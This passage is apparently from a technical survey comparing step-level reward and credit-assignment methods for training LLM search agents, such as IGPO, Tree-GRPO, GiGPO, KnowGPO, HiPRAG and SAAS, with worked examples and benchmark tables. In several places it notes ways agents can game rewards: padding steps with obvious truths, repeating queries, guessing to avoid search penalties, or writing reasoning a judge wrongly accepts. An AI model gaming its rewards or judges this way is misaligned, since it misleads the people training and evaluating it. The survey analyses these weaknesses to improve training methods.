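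With a 7-billion-parameter model, Search-P1 averaged 47.3%, compared with 39.6% for Search-R1. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because Xia and colleagues count an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer, while their Search-R1 figures are almost identical to the exact-match figures in the DeSA comparison. Tests that removed parts of Search-P1 avoid this problem. The average fell to 42.0% without the reference score and to 44.2% without the agent's own plan, so letting the agent depart from the reference helped, though less than the reference itself.

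Preparing the references took an average of 1.91 model calls for each of 90,000 questions, or about 172,000 calls. Training also needs a judge for the rollouts, and replacing the default judge with an 8-billion-parameter model lowered average accuracy by 3.2 points. Designers could avoid much of this computation by rewarding retrieval without a reference, but agents can learn to game such a reward.

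## Credit estimated from the agent's own rollouts

A designer who has only questions and reference answers can still give different searches different credit. One method measures how likely the agent is to give the reference answer before and after each search. Another compares rollouts that share a beginning, or pass through the same situation, and then diverge. A third group of methods compares rollouts by the facts the agent found in them, although the published versions need outside help.

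### How much a search raises the answer's probability

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, take the step reward from the agent's own probabilities. After each search, the software attaches the reference answer to the rollout so far, as if the agent had decided to answer, and computes how probable the model finds it. If ℓ_t is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after search *t*, the reward is

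r_t = ℓ_t − ℓ_(t−1)

The method is called IGPO, and its reward is called information gain. Unlike StepSearch's reward of the same name, it does not require gold documents. Its formula is closer to PiCA's, but without PiCA's second model.

IGPO then normalises the search rewards across the whole group, as GRPO does, and normalises the final-answer scores separately. Each search gets the sum of its own normalised reward and all later ones in the rollout, including the answer's.

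In the invented example below, two rollouts on the Einstein question start with the same search. In the first, the agent then looks up Einstein's education and answers "Zurich", while in the second it looks up Berlin and answers "Berlin".

| Rollout | Search | Probability of "Zurich" | Reward | Normalised | Final credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Nobel Prize photoelectric effect physicist" | 5% to 10% | +0.69 | 0 | +2.41 |
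| 1 | "Albert Einstein education" | 10% to 80% | +2.08 | +1.41 | +2.41 |
| 2 | "Nobel Prize photoelectric effect physicist" | 5% to 10% | +0.69 | 0 | −2.41 |
| 2 | "Albert Einstein Berlin" | 10% to 5% | −0.69 | −1.41 | −2.41 |

The correct answer adds +1 to both searches in the first rollout, and the wrong answer adds −1 to both in the second. The second queries rightly get very different credit. But the opening query also gets +2.41 in one rollout and −2.41 in the other, because its credit includes the credit for everything that follows. Plain GRPO would have given it +1 and −1. IGPO therefore doesn't stop a failed rollout from penalising a sound first search.

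IGPO helps more clearly when every answer in a group gets the same score. If both rollouts had answered wrongly, GRPO would have provided no training signal, while IGPO would still have given the education query +1.41 and the Berlin query −1.41.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with a live web search engine, 16 rollouts per question and up to ten turns per rollout. The table gives average token F1 over seven benchmarks, in percent.

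| Reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

Information gain alone did slightly better than the final-answer reward alone, and the two together did much better than either. For the larger model, the combined reward added 14.4 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 7.7 on MuSiQue, compared with 3.6 to 6.1 on the three single-hop benchmarks. To get all the probabilities in a single pass through the model, the software appends one copy of the answer per turn to the finished rollout and hides from each copy everything that came after its turn. The extra computation made a training step less than 0.02% longer.

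### Real results against random ones

IGPO's reward covers everything that happens in a turn, including the agent's reasoning. An agent that writes "probably Zurich" from memory could raise the answer's probability before it has found any evidence. *IG-Search* tries to isolate the search results by comparing them with results from unrelated questions:

IG_t = ℓ(answer | real results) − average of ℓ(answer | random results)

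The earlier part of the rollout is the same in both terms. The software replaces only the latest results and the agent's short summary of them, and averages over three random replacements.

One published example uses the question "Who is the father of the father of modern experimental psychology?" The first search identifies Wilhelm Wundt, and the passage also names his father, Maximilian. The answer's average log-probability is −2.07 with the real results and −3.59 with random ones, so the search scores 1.52. A second search, for Wundt's father, gives −0.41 with the real results and −1.15 with random ones. Its score is lower, at 0.74, because the agent had already seen the name.

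This score changes the advantage of the query's own tokens and nothing else:

new advantage = GRPO advantage + 0.3 × IG / (number of tokens in the query)

If the first query had five tokens, each would gain 0.3 × 1.52 / 5, or about 0.09. In a failed rollout with an advantage of −0.5, each token of the good query would still get about −0.41. The adjustment is therefore too small to reverse most misplaced penalties, and it probably matters most when the GRPO advantage is zero. A zero advantage was common early in training, when all five rollouts failed on about 58% of questions. By step 200, that share had fallen to 10%.

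Raw scores of this kind are noisy, so the method sets scores between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero, multiplies the remaining negative scores by 0.1, and compresses any score above 3. It also divides by the length of the query to remove an incentive to write long ones. The table shows a 3-billion-parameter model's average exact match over seven benchmarks when each of these steps was left out.

| Version | Average exact match (%) |
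|---|---|
| Full method | 43.0 |
| Without compression of large scores | 42.0 |
| Without the zero band | 41.6 |
| Without division by query length | 40.8 |
| Without any information gain | 40.3 |
| With negative scores at full strength | 39.1 |

Full-strength penalties were worse than no step reward. The agent learned to avoid them by searching less, and its average fell towards one search per question, while the normal version settled at about 1.85. A reward meant to improve searching can therefore cause shallow retrieval if it penalizes bad searches too heavily. Removing the penalties also lowered accuracy slightly.

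Over three training runs each, the full method averaged 43.0% and AutoRefine, the system it builds on, averaged 40.5%. The improvement was 2.1 points at 7 billion parameters and 2.3 at 14 billion. Both systems also reward the agent when its summaries contain the reference answer, so these results show what information gain adds to an existing retrieval reward. Computing information gain made each training step 6.4% longer.

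### When the probabilities mislead

Both methods assume that useful evidence makes the model more likely to give the reference answer. This seems to hold on average. In *IG-Search*, information gain was higher in correct rollouts than in incorrect ones throughout training. On multi-hop questions, the trained agent's information gain averaged 0.91 for the first search, 0.68 for the second and 0.31 for the third, so later searches still contributed.

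The assumption can fail for individual searches. When the model already knows the answer, good results may only distract it. For example, a search for the year the Eiffel Tower was completed returned a passage that mentioned both 1887 and 1889. The search scored −0.24 because the model was more confident of 1889 when given random passages instead. The zero band exists partly to remove cases like this.

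The first hop of a multi-hop question can also lower the answer's probability. Wang and colleagues describe a rollout that had to find the birthday of Augusta Marie of Holstein-Gottorp's mother. The agent first looked up Augusta Marie, which returned her own dates and scored −0.39. The next two searches found her mother and then her mother's birthday, and scored 0.45 and 0.78. The first search looks like a reasonable way to begin, though Wang and colleagues count it as a failed retrieval. IGPO adds later rewards to a search's own score, which helps here because the three raw scores sum to +0.84.

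Ambiguous questions cause a different problem. The reference answer to one HotpotQA question, "Who is the author of Childhood?", is Leo Tolstoy. When the agent settled on Nathalie Sarraute, who also wrote a book with that title, it got −0.81. A final-answer reward would have marked this answer wrong too, but IGPO also penalises the search behind it. Wang and colleagues found many such questions in the training data and consider them the main reason IGPO sometimes does worse than GRPO.

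They also tested whether IGPO encourages right answers with poor reasoning. They took questions that both agents had answered correctly, removed the final answers, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro work out each answer from the reasoning alone. For the larger model, it succeeded on 92.0% of the IGPO rollouts and 89.0% of the GRPO rollouts, which suggests that IGPO's reasoning is at least as informative as GRPO's. But reasoning that states a remembered answer would also pass, so the test can't show that the answers came from searching. IGPO also doesn't reliably keep agents searching, since it was used to train the agent mentioned earlier that averaged 1.00 searches per question.

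Other designs change how the reward treats falling confidence, or whose confidence it measures. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) sets negative changes to zero, so an agent isn't penalized when its confidence drops temporarily. This would avoid penalizing the search for Augusta Marie, but it could also recreate the problem of the circling bicycle, because an agent could repeatedly lose confidence and be rewarded for regaining it. Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, take the probabilities from a separate teacher model and use the kind of potential that Ng and colleagues described. With a 7-billion-parameter model, their method improved average exact match by 11.8% relative to PPO.

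### Branching from a shared beginning

*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) estimates credit from final answers alone by making rollouts share their beginnings. Its method, Tree-GRPO, first samples a few complete rollouts, each the trunk of a tree. It then picks random steps, excluding final answers, and has the agent continue afresh from each. Two rollouts in the same tree are identical up to the point where they branch, so any difference in their rewards must come from what happened afterwards.

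The method gives each rollout the sum of two advantages. The first compares the rollout with the others in its tree, and the second compares it with the rollouts from all the trees. Suppose there are two trees with two rollouts each, and one tree starts by finding Einstein and the other by finding Philipp Lenard.

| First search finds | Second search | Reward | Within tree | Across trees | Total |
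|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | "Albert Einstein education" | 1 | +1 | +1.73 | +2.73 |
| Einstein | "Albert Einstein Berlin" | 0 | −1 | −0.58 | −1.58 |
| Lenard | "Philipp Lenard education" | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Lenard | "Philipp Lenard career" | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The two queries about Einstein get +2.73 and −1.58. A shared search gets the sum of the credit from every rollout that includes it, so the search that found Einstein gets 2.73 − 1.58 = +1.15, and the one that found Lenard gets −1.15. Unlike IGPO in the earlier example, Tree-GRPO gives the correct first search positive credit, even though one of its two continuations failed.

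Sharing beginnings also saves computation. A branch from a random step takes about half as much computation as a full rollout, so two trees with two extra branches each give six rollouts for roughly the computation of four. The published formula omits the number of trees from one term, but the procedure and the claimed saving of about 1.5 times both imply that it belongs there. Ji and colleagues report that a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way with a quarter of the rollout budget outperformed one trained with ordinary GRPO.

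The Tree-GRPO paper also shows that, when rewards are either 0 or 1, the within-tree comparison pushes the model in the same direction as direct preference optimisation on pairs of continuations, but the two methods weight the pairs differently. Tree-GRPO weights each pair by p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success from the branch point, so it learns most from branch points where the outcome is most uncertain.

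The method uses the final answer to judge what the agent did after the branch, which is often unreliable with only one or two continuations. If the agent had found Einstein's education and then misread the passage, the education query would have got the same penalty as the Berlin query. More branches would average out such errors but take more compute. Using fewer trees with more branches each would avoid the extra compute but reduce the variety of first searches. If the rollouts in a tree all succeed or all fail, comparing them adds nothing.

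Random branching can also miss the step that mattered, especially in rollouts with dozens of steps. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) addresses this by computing how much each partial rollout has raised the answer's probability and using the result to decide which ones to extend. *TreeHCA* (2026) describes another method, AT²PO, that chooses branch points partly by how uncertain the model was about the tokens it wrote.

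### Matching states across rollouts

Rollouts sometimes reach the same situation without any deliberate branching. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these coincidences in a method called GiGPO. After sampling an ordinary group of rollouts, the software finds every point at which the environment was in the same state and compares what the agent did next. For a search agent, the state can be the latest results. Each action's return is the final reward, discounted by how many steps later it arrives:

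R = γ^(steps until the answer) × final reward

The step advantage is this return minus the mean return of all actions taken from the same state, divided by the standard deviation of those returns. GiGPO adds it to the rollout's GRPO advantage.

Suppose three rollouts run the same initial search and get the same passages about Einstein. The first looks up Einstein's education and answers correctly. The second repeats the initial search, gets the same passages, and then looks up his education. The third looks up Berlin and fails. With γ = 0.9, they compare as follows.

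| Rollout | Next query | Return | Step advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Albert Einstein education" | 0.90 | +0.65 |
| 2 | The first query again | 0.81 | +0.42 |
| 2 | "Albert Einstein education" | 0.90 | +0.65 |
| 3 | "Albert Einstein Berlin" | 0 | −1.72 |

The education query gets more credit than the repeat, which only delayed the answer, and far more than the Berlin query. The repeat still gets positive credit because the rollout recovered.

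GiGPO needs no extra rollouts, and finding and comparing the matches adds about half a second to a six-minute training iteration. Feng and colleagues tested it on two tasks in which states often recur. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, a 7-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 90.8% with GiGPO, compared with 77.6% with GRPO. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the rate rose from 66.1% to as much as 75.2%. More than 65% of the states in ALFWorld appeared more than once in a group, as one would expect in a household with a limited number of rooms and objects.

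The results on search questions are less convincing. *IG-Search* reports that GiGPO averaged 42.1% exact match with a 3-billion-parameter model, 0.9 points behind IG-Search's instruct model. But GiGPO's average is raised by Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions on which it scored 64.1% and IG-Search scored 42.4%. Without Bamboogle, GiGPO averages 38.4% and IG-Search 43.1%. On MuSiQue, GiGPO scored 12.6%, almost the same as Search-R1's 12.4%.

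Matching states is harder in open-ended search, because a small change in a query can bring back different passages. Chen and colleagues examined 55,571 steps from 5,922 rollouts, treating two steps as matching if their retrieved text had a similarity of at least 0.9. Only 51.8% of the steps matched any other step. A step without a match gets no step advantage, so GiGPO falls back on plain GRPO for that step.

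A false match does more damage than a missing one. Chen and colleagues found two steps whose results had a similarity of 0.987, although one agent had established none of the 12 required facts and the other had established eight. GiGPO would compare their next searches as if both agents had made the same progress.

### Distance on a graph of facts

*Beyond Trajectory Rewards* tries to measure progress directly, rather than infer it from similar text, by using a graph of linked entities that includes the answer. An entity *d* links from the answer is worth 2^(−d). If the graph for the Einstein question links Einstein to both Zurich and Berlin, Zurich is worth 1, Einstein 1/2 and Berlin 1/4. The education query earns 1 when Zurich first appears in the results, while the Berlin query earns 1/4. The agent earns the same amount again when its reasoning first mentions an entity from the results,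 because agents often retrieve useful facts and then ignore them.

The method normalises these rewards within each rollout and limits them to between −1 and 1. If the result is s_t and the rollout's GRPO advantage is A, the step's advantage is

A_t = A + λ × |A| × s_t

With λ at 0.5, for example, the steps of a failed rollout with an advantage of −0.5 would get advantages between −0.75 and −0.25, so even the best searches in a failed rollout are penalized, though less than the others. When every rollout fails, A is 0 and the graph adds nothing, so this method lacks the main benefit of IGPO and IG-Search.

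The researchers built the graph while generating their 1,000 training questions, not from the rollouts, and used a language model to check it. A developer with only questions and answers would have to build one first. The method also assumes that the graph covers every sensible route, so a useful entity missing from it would earn no credit. Yet a biography that mentions Zurich would earn full credit even if it didn't cover Einstein's studies.

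The gap in distance between correct and incorrect rollouts grew from about one link after the first step to about two by the fourth. In tests with 8- and 30-billion-parameter models, the method beat GRPO on four hard web-search benchmarks. The smaller model also beat one trained with ARPO, which branches its rollouts, while using the same number of rollouts and fewer training resources.

### Grouping rollouts by what they have found

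Like GiGPO, KnowGPO, from Chen and colleagues, compares actions taken from the same state, but it defines a state differently. It gives each question a checklist of the facts needed to reach the answer. For the Einstein question, the two facts would be that Einstein won the prize for explaining the photoelectric effect and that he studied in Zurich. A language model reads each search result and ticks off any facts the result establishes. Two agents are in the same state if their checklists have the same facts ticked, however they found them.

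Each search is rewarded for the number of new facts it establishes, and this reward is compared with those of other searches from the same state. Once two agents have identified Einstein, the education query gets a reward of 1 and the Berlin query gets 0. These become advantages of +1 and −1 if no other rollout is in that state. The two searches can be compared even if the agents identified Einstein through different pages. The search advantage has a weight of 30% in the total, and the ordinary GRPO advantage has the remaining 70%.

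Of the same 55,571 steps, 97.8% matched at least one other step. Chen and colleagues then trained the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model separately with four methods, using the same data. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three evaluation runs. BrowseComp-ZH is the Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp. The last row uses KnowGPO with the search-advantage weight set to zero.

| Training | BrowseComp-ZH | GAIA | Xbench 2505 | Xbench 2510 | Average |
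|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 30.1 | 31.1 | 39.0 | 29.0 | 32.3 |
| GRPO | 32.9 | 35.0 | 46.0 | 34.0 | 37.0 |
| GiGPO | 37.3 | 35.0 | 44.0 | 35.0 | 37.8 |
| IGPO | 32.2 | 37.9 | 46.0 | 34.0 | 37.5 |
| KnowGPO | 38.8 | 40.2 | 48.0 | 36.0 | 40.8 |
| KnowGPO, zero weight | 34.0 | 34.0 | 45.0 | 28.0 | 35.3 |

KnowGPO scored highest on every benchmark, while IGPO and GiGPO barely improved on GRPO overall. IGPO gained half a point, far less than the 8.3 points that Wang and colleagues reported on easier questions.

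The last row is a reason for caution. Chen and colleagues suggest that grouping by facts helps even at zero weight, but by their formula the grouping then has no effect and the method reduces to GRPO. The zero-weight version and GRPO still differ by six points on Xbench 2510, where KnowGPO beat GRPO by only two. KnowGPO's average lead of 3.8 points is larger than the 1.7-point average gap between those two versions, but not by enough to show that KnowGPO is better without repeated training runs.

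The ablations suggest that the checklist and the grouping both help. Adding the reward for new facts to GRPO without grouping gave an average of 38.4%. Keeping the groups but replacing that reward with GiGPO's discounted final reward gave 37.4%, which fits the idea that a reward given many steps later is a noisy measure of how useful a single search was.

This method assumes that each question has a fixed list of necessary facts and that the checking model recognises them. If the model misses one, a useful search gets no credit and later steps go into the wrong group. The same happens when an agent reaches the answer through facts that aren't on the list.

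Checking the facts took 356 seconds per training iteration, while generating the rollouts took 2,574 seconds. The checks ran during the next round of rollouts, so they added almost no training time, but they require calls to a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Building the checklist also requires at least one successful rollout per question, so KnowGPO can't train on questions that no available agent has solved.

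## Search steps graded by another model or by need

A language model can judge a search directly, without a checklist of facts like KnowGPO's. HiPRAG and contribution-weighted GRPO use such a judge during training. ReasonRAG scores a step by how well attempts that continue from it turn out. SAAS first tests whether the agent needs to search at all, and only then discourages searching.

### Checking for needless and missing searches

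*HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the agent's output format so that software can split each rollout into steps. In Search-R1's format, one stretch of reasoning often mixes the conclusion from the last search with the plan for the next, and nothing marks facts the agent recalled from memory. HiPRAG prompts the agent to tag each step separately. A search step contains reasoning, a query, the results and a conclusion, while a non-search step contains only reasoning and a conclusion.

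To test a search step, the software gives the agent the query as a plain question, without access to the search engine. GPT-4.1 mini then compares the agent's answer with the conclusion it reached by searching. If they mean the same thing, the step counts as over-search. For a non-search step, GPT-5 mini checks whether the reasoning and conclusion are true and logical. If they aren't, the step counts as under-search, on the assumption that the agent should have looked the fact up.

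The reward is

R = (1 − λ_f) × A + λ_f × F + λ_p × A × F × (good steps / all steps)

where A is 1 if the answer contains the reference answer, F is 1 if the format is correct, and a good step is one that passes its test. In the main experiments λ_f is 0.2 and λ_p is 0.4. Suppose an agent knows that Einstein explained the photoelectric effect, but not where he studied, and always uses the correct format.

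| Rollout | Good steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls Einstein, searches for his education, answers "Zurich" | 2 of 2 | 1.4 |
| Searches for the physicist, searches for his education, answers "Zurich" | 1 of 2 | 1.2 |
| Recalls Einstein, searches for his education, answers "Bern" | 2 of 2 | 0.2 |

The bonus requires a correct answer, so the good search in the third rollout gets no bonus. The over-search test only checks whether the agent could have answered a query from memory. If it couldn't, it can repeat the query several times and every repeat will count as a good step. Because the bonus depends on the share of good steps, an agent could in principle also raise it by adding steps that state obvious truths.

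### HiPRAG's results

The table compares agents trained with and without the bonus. Accuracy is the percentage of answers that contain the reference answer, across all questions in seven benchmarks. The over-search rate is a share of search steps, and the under-search rate is a share of non-search steps.

| Model and algorithm | Accuracy (%) | Over-search (%) | Under-search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
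| Llama 3.2 3B instruct, PPO | 56.4 to 64.8 | 7.3 to 6.0 | 57.6 to 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B base, PPO | 60.3 to 65.4 | 3.8 to 3.2 | 44.0 to 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B instruct, PPO | 59.3 to 64.1 | 6.1 to 4.9 | 47.5 to 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B instruct, GRPO | 58.5 to 64.4 | 8.4 to 4.1 | 52.1 to 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B instruct, PPO | 53.3 to 64.5 | 7.6 to 6.2 | 33.9 to 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B instruct, GRPO | 61.2 to 67.2 | 5.2 to 2.3 | 43.3 to 32.6 |

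Accuracy rose by about 5 points or more in every comparison. The largest gain, 11.2 points, was over a weak baseline, a 7-billion-parameter model that scored lower than the 3-billion-parameter model trained the same way.

Measured on the same test, over-search fell from 5.2% to 2.3%. The abstract describes a much larger fall, from over 27% to 2.3%, because it takes the 27% from *Search Wisely*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers that used a different test. The under-search result for the 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO is also uncertain, because the summary shows the rate falling from 33.9% to 29.0%, while the benchmark-by-benchmark results show it rising from 29.0% to 33.9%.

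In one example, the agents had to find where the performer of "Slow Down (Lacy J. Dalton Song)" was born. The agent trained without the bonus overlooked the name in brackets. It searched twice for who performed "Slow Down", in nearly the same words, and then looked up the birthplaces of three other artists who had recorded songs with that title. The HiPRAG agent read the name in the question and searched once.

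Wu and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter instruct model with each test alone, using PPO.

| Steps that count towards the bonus | Accuracy (%) | Over-search (%) | Under-search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| Search steps only | 58.8 | 4.9 | 52.7 |
| Non-search steps only | 63.3 | 6.6 | 16.9 |
| Both | 64.1 | 4.9 | 38.1 |

Checking the non-search steps produced 4.0 points of HiPRAG's 4.8-point gain. When training only discouraged needless searches, the agent made errors from memory more often and its accuracy fell slightly. Catching missing searches is therefore the useful part of HiPRAG for an agent with shallow retrieval.

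### Moving credit within a successful rollout

HiPRAG adds its judges' verdicts to the reward. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026) keep the exact-match reward unchanged and use a judge only to decide which searches get the credit. Their method, CW-GRPO, checks whether each search round's results are relevant and new, and whether the agent's reasoning follows from the evidence so far. For each round, p_t is 1 if it passes both tests and 0 otherwise.

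For a successful rollout with *n* searches and a GRPO advantage of A, search *t* gets

A_t = A × n × e^(αp_t) / (e^(αp_1) + … + e^(αp_n))

The constant α controls how sharply the method favors rounds that pass. When α is 0, every search gets A, as in plain GRPO. In the main experiments, α is infinite, so the passing rounds share all the credit equally.

The earlier rollout searched for solar panels, then found Einstein, then found Zurich, and had an advantage of +2. If the judge passes the last two searches, each gets 2 × 3 × 1/2 = +3, and the solar panel search gets 0.

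CW-GRPO does not adjust failed rollouts, so it still penalises the good queries in them. Wang and colleagues argue that blame is too hard to assign in these cases. A search may find nothing because the corpus lacks the document, and a query that looks repetitive may be a sensible check.

The formula also still rewards searches in some lucky successes. If a rollout has only one search, that search gets the full advantage whatever the judge decides. If no search passes, all the searches share the credit equally. An agent that makes one irrelevant search and then correctly guesses "Zurich" gets as much credit for that search as it would under plain GRPO.

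Wang and colleagues tested CW-GRPO on 400 questions that a 72-billion-parameter model had answered wrongly, and told the agents not to use memory beyond common sense. The table gives exact match in percent, averaged over four attempts per question.

| Training | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.56 | 25.50 |
| Exact match, PPO | 21.06 | 30.19 |
| Exact match, GRPO | 21.00 | 29.88 |
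| CW-GRPO | 22.31 | 31.38 |

The reported gains over GRPO, 6.3% and 5.0%, are relative. The absolute gains are 1.3 and 1.5 points, or five to six questions out of 400, which could easily come from variation between training runs. Removing either test lowered the larger model's score to 29.19% or 28.56%, both below plain GRPO. Either the two tests only work together, or differences of this size are mostly noise.

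### Whether a few searches do most of the work

Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the contribution comes from a few informative rounds. Their main evidence is that accuracy generally rose as α increased. The larger model scored 29.88% with α at 0, 29.69% at 1, 30.63% at 3, 30.50% at 5 and 31.38% at infinity.

This evidence is indirect, and another of their figures suggests the opposite. During training, only 13.84% of the search rounds in successful rollouts got no credit, so the contribution doesn't seem to be concentrated in a few rounds.

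Their hand-labelled sample of 97 search rounds, drawn from successful rollouts of varied lengths, gives a clearer picture.

| Searches in the rollout | Rounds labelled | Passed both tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 85 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 |
| 4 or more | 42 | 43 |

If the sample contains every round of each rollout, the two-search rollouts averaged 1.7 useful searches and the three-search rollouts averaged 1.8. This is about what we would expect if most of the questions needed one or two facts. The claim of concentration therefore fits long rollouts much better than short ones, because the extra searches in long rollouts often add nothing.

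### Scoring steps by exploring alternatives

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced ReasonRAG in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*. Before training, it uses GPT-4o to explore different ways to continue a rollout. At each point, GPT-4o can write a query, pick out evidence from the results, or answer. Monte Carlo tree search selects which branches to extend, favoring those that have scored well and those it has rarely tried.

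To score a partial rollout, the software completes it *k* times and computes

Q = average of F1 × α^(total steps)

where α, a number of at most 1, makes longer routes worth less. Suppose α is 0.9 and GPT-4o has just identified Einstein, which took a query and an evidence step. If it searches for Einstein's education, extracts the evidence and answers "Zurich", the rollout has five steps and scores 0.9^5, or about 0.59. If it searches for Einstein's time in Berlin, one continuation might fail while another recovers in seven steps, for an average of about 0.24. The two queries then form a preference pair, with the education query preferred.

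Discounting long routes can also reward guessing. If GPT-4o skips the second search and answers "Zurich" from memory, the rollout has only three steps and scores about 0.73, more than the rollout that includes the second search. Training on the pair would teach a smaller student to answer at that point, even if it doesn't know where Einstein studied.

Zhang and colleagues started with 9,000 questions and, after filtering, kept 13,289 preference pairs from 4,603 of them. About a quarter of the pairs concern queries, a third concern evidence and the rest concern answers. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B instruct on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, which BOUND also uses.

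Across five benchmarks, ReasonRAG averaged 34.4% exact match and 42.3% token F1, compared with 32.8% and 40.7% for Search-R1. It used about 5,000 training questions, while Search-R1 used 90,000. The next table compares ways of training the same model within ReasonRAG's workflow.

| Training | Exact match (%) | Token F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 32.8 |
| Imitation of the preferred steps | 23.9 | 32.0 |
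| Final-answer reward, 5,000 questions | 21.3 | 28.9 |
| Final-answer reward, 10,000 questions | 32.0 | 39.9 |
| Preference pairs, 5,000 questions | 34.5 | 42.3 |

With 5,000 questions, training on the final-answer reward left the model slightly worse than no training. With 10,000, the model came within 2.5 points of ReasonRAG. In this test, the final-answer reward needed about twice as many questions, not 18 times as many.

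Counting training questions also makes ReasonRAG look more data-efficient than it is, because each question comes with many attempts by GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the student. Training the student just to imitate the preferred steps barely helped, so its gains seem to depend on the contrast between better and worse steps as well as on GPT-4o's example.

### Why a penalty per search can backfire

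ReasonRAG discounts every step, even when the question needs it. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong when training applies a fixed penalty to searches.

They began with the opposite problem from shallow retrieval, an agent that searched too much. Under a final-answer reward, by step 50 it was searching at least once before almost every answer. Later in training, about half of its searches came after it already had enough evidence. When they added a fixed penalty for search calls, searches fell sharply, accuracy dropped below that of the unpenalised agent, and training collapsed around step 250.

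A fixed penalty applies equally to necessary and needless searches. GRPO can make this worse when every answer in a group is wrong. Suppose five failed rollouts make 0, 1, 2, 2 and 3 searches, with a penalty of 0.05 per search. Their rewards then differ only by the penalty, so the rollout that guessed without searching gets an advantage of about +1.57 and the one that searched most gets −1.37. As with a small format reward, shrinking the penalty wouldn't change these advantages. Tang and colleagues attribute the collapse to excessive suppression of searches, and this is one way it could happen.

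The right amount of searching also changes as the agent learns. The share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at training step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, so a search limit chosen before training would soon be out of date.

### Estimating whether a question needs evidence

SAAS uses the agent's current performance to estimate the need for evidence. For each question, it samples four rollouts with search disabled and four with search enabled, then sorts the question into one of three categories.

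| Category | Condition | Penalty for *N* searches |
|---|---|---|
| No search needed | At least two rollouts without search are correct | 0.05 × N |
| Search needed | None without search is correct, but at least one with search is | 0.05 × max(0, N − N_min) |
| Undetermined | Anything else | 0 |

N_min is the smallest number of searches in any correct rollout on that question. The penalty applies only when the answer is fully correct, so a wrong guess gains no advantage from skipped searches. SAAS computes advantages separately for rollouts with and without search. Training starts with token F1 alone, and the penalty begins only once accuracy on held-out questions stops improving.

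A lucky guess can still set N_min too low. Suppose all four search-enabled rollouts answer "Zurich". Three of them ran two careful searches each, and the fourth guessed after a single search whose results mentioned Einstein's professorship there. N_min is then 1, so the careful rollouts each lose 0.05 in reward. GRPO gives the lucky rollout an advantage of +1.73 and the careful ones −0.58.

Tang and colleagues compared SAAS with GRPO trained on token F1 alone. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the averages cover seven benchmarks.

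| Model | GRPO accuracy (%) | GRPO searches | SAAS accuracy (%) | SAAS searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.5 | 2.26 | 45.8 | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.2 | 2.94 | 48.7 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 4B | 53.6 | 2.21 | 52.8 | 1.25 |

SAAS cut searches by 43% to 67% and lost 0.7 to 1.5 points of accuracy. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the losses were mostly on multi-hop questions. Accuracy fell by 4.0 points on HotpotQA, 3.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.7 on MuSiQue, while the three single-hop benchmarks changed by 0.6 points or less. On HotpotQA the agent averaged 0.96 searches per question, compared with 3.02 under GRPO. SAAS therefore removed many wasted searches, but probably some useful ones too.

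Both safeguards against suppressing searches too early seem important. When the penalty applied from the start, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%. When SAAS classified questions only once, using the untrained model, its accuracy fell to 42.8%.

The same experiments cast doubt on whether HiPRAG reduces searching. Wu and colleagues reported that a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 1.75 searches with HiPRAG, down from 2.45 with Search-R1. In Tang and colleagues' tests, HiPRAG searched more than Search-R1 at both sizes, with 1.89 searches against 1.47 for the smaller model and 2.19 against 1.25 for the larger. It was also more accurate than Search-R1, and at 7 billion parameters it beat SAAS by 1.1 points. Much of the disagreement comes from the smaller Search-R1 agent, which searched far more in Wu and colleagues' tests than in Tang and colleagues'.

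### How reliable the judges are

Wu and colleagues checked HiPRAG's tests by hand on 200 rollouts and found the over-search test 98.3% accurate and the under-search test 95.6% accurate. The 98.3% is less impressive than it looks because only about 2% to 8% of search steps in their experiments counted as over-search, so a test that never reported any would be right at least 92% of the time. Under-search was far more common, so the 95.6% is better evidence that the under-search test works.

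In CW-GRPO, the judge's verdicts matched a human annotator's on about 96% of the 97 labelled rounds. About 40% of those rounds failed at least one test, so a judge that passed everything would not have matched this well. But the sample is small, only one person labelled it, and Wang and colleagues refined the judge's instructions as part of the same calibration. The rounds also came from agents trained with plain GRPO, so the check can't show whether an agent trained with CW-GRPO learns to write reasoning that the judge wrongly accepts.

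HiPRAG's under-search judge relies on knowledge from its training, so it might reject a statement that was true in the 2018 copy of Wikipedia but has since become false. CW-GRPO instead gives its judge the 2018 date and instructs it to use only the conversation and the retrieved documents. It also instructs the judge to fail a round if the agent confuses two similar names.

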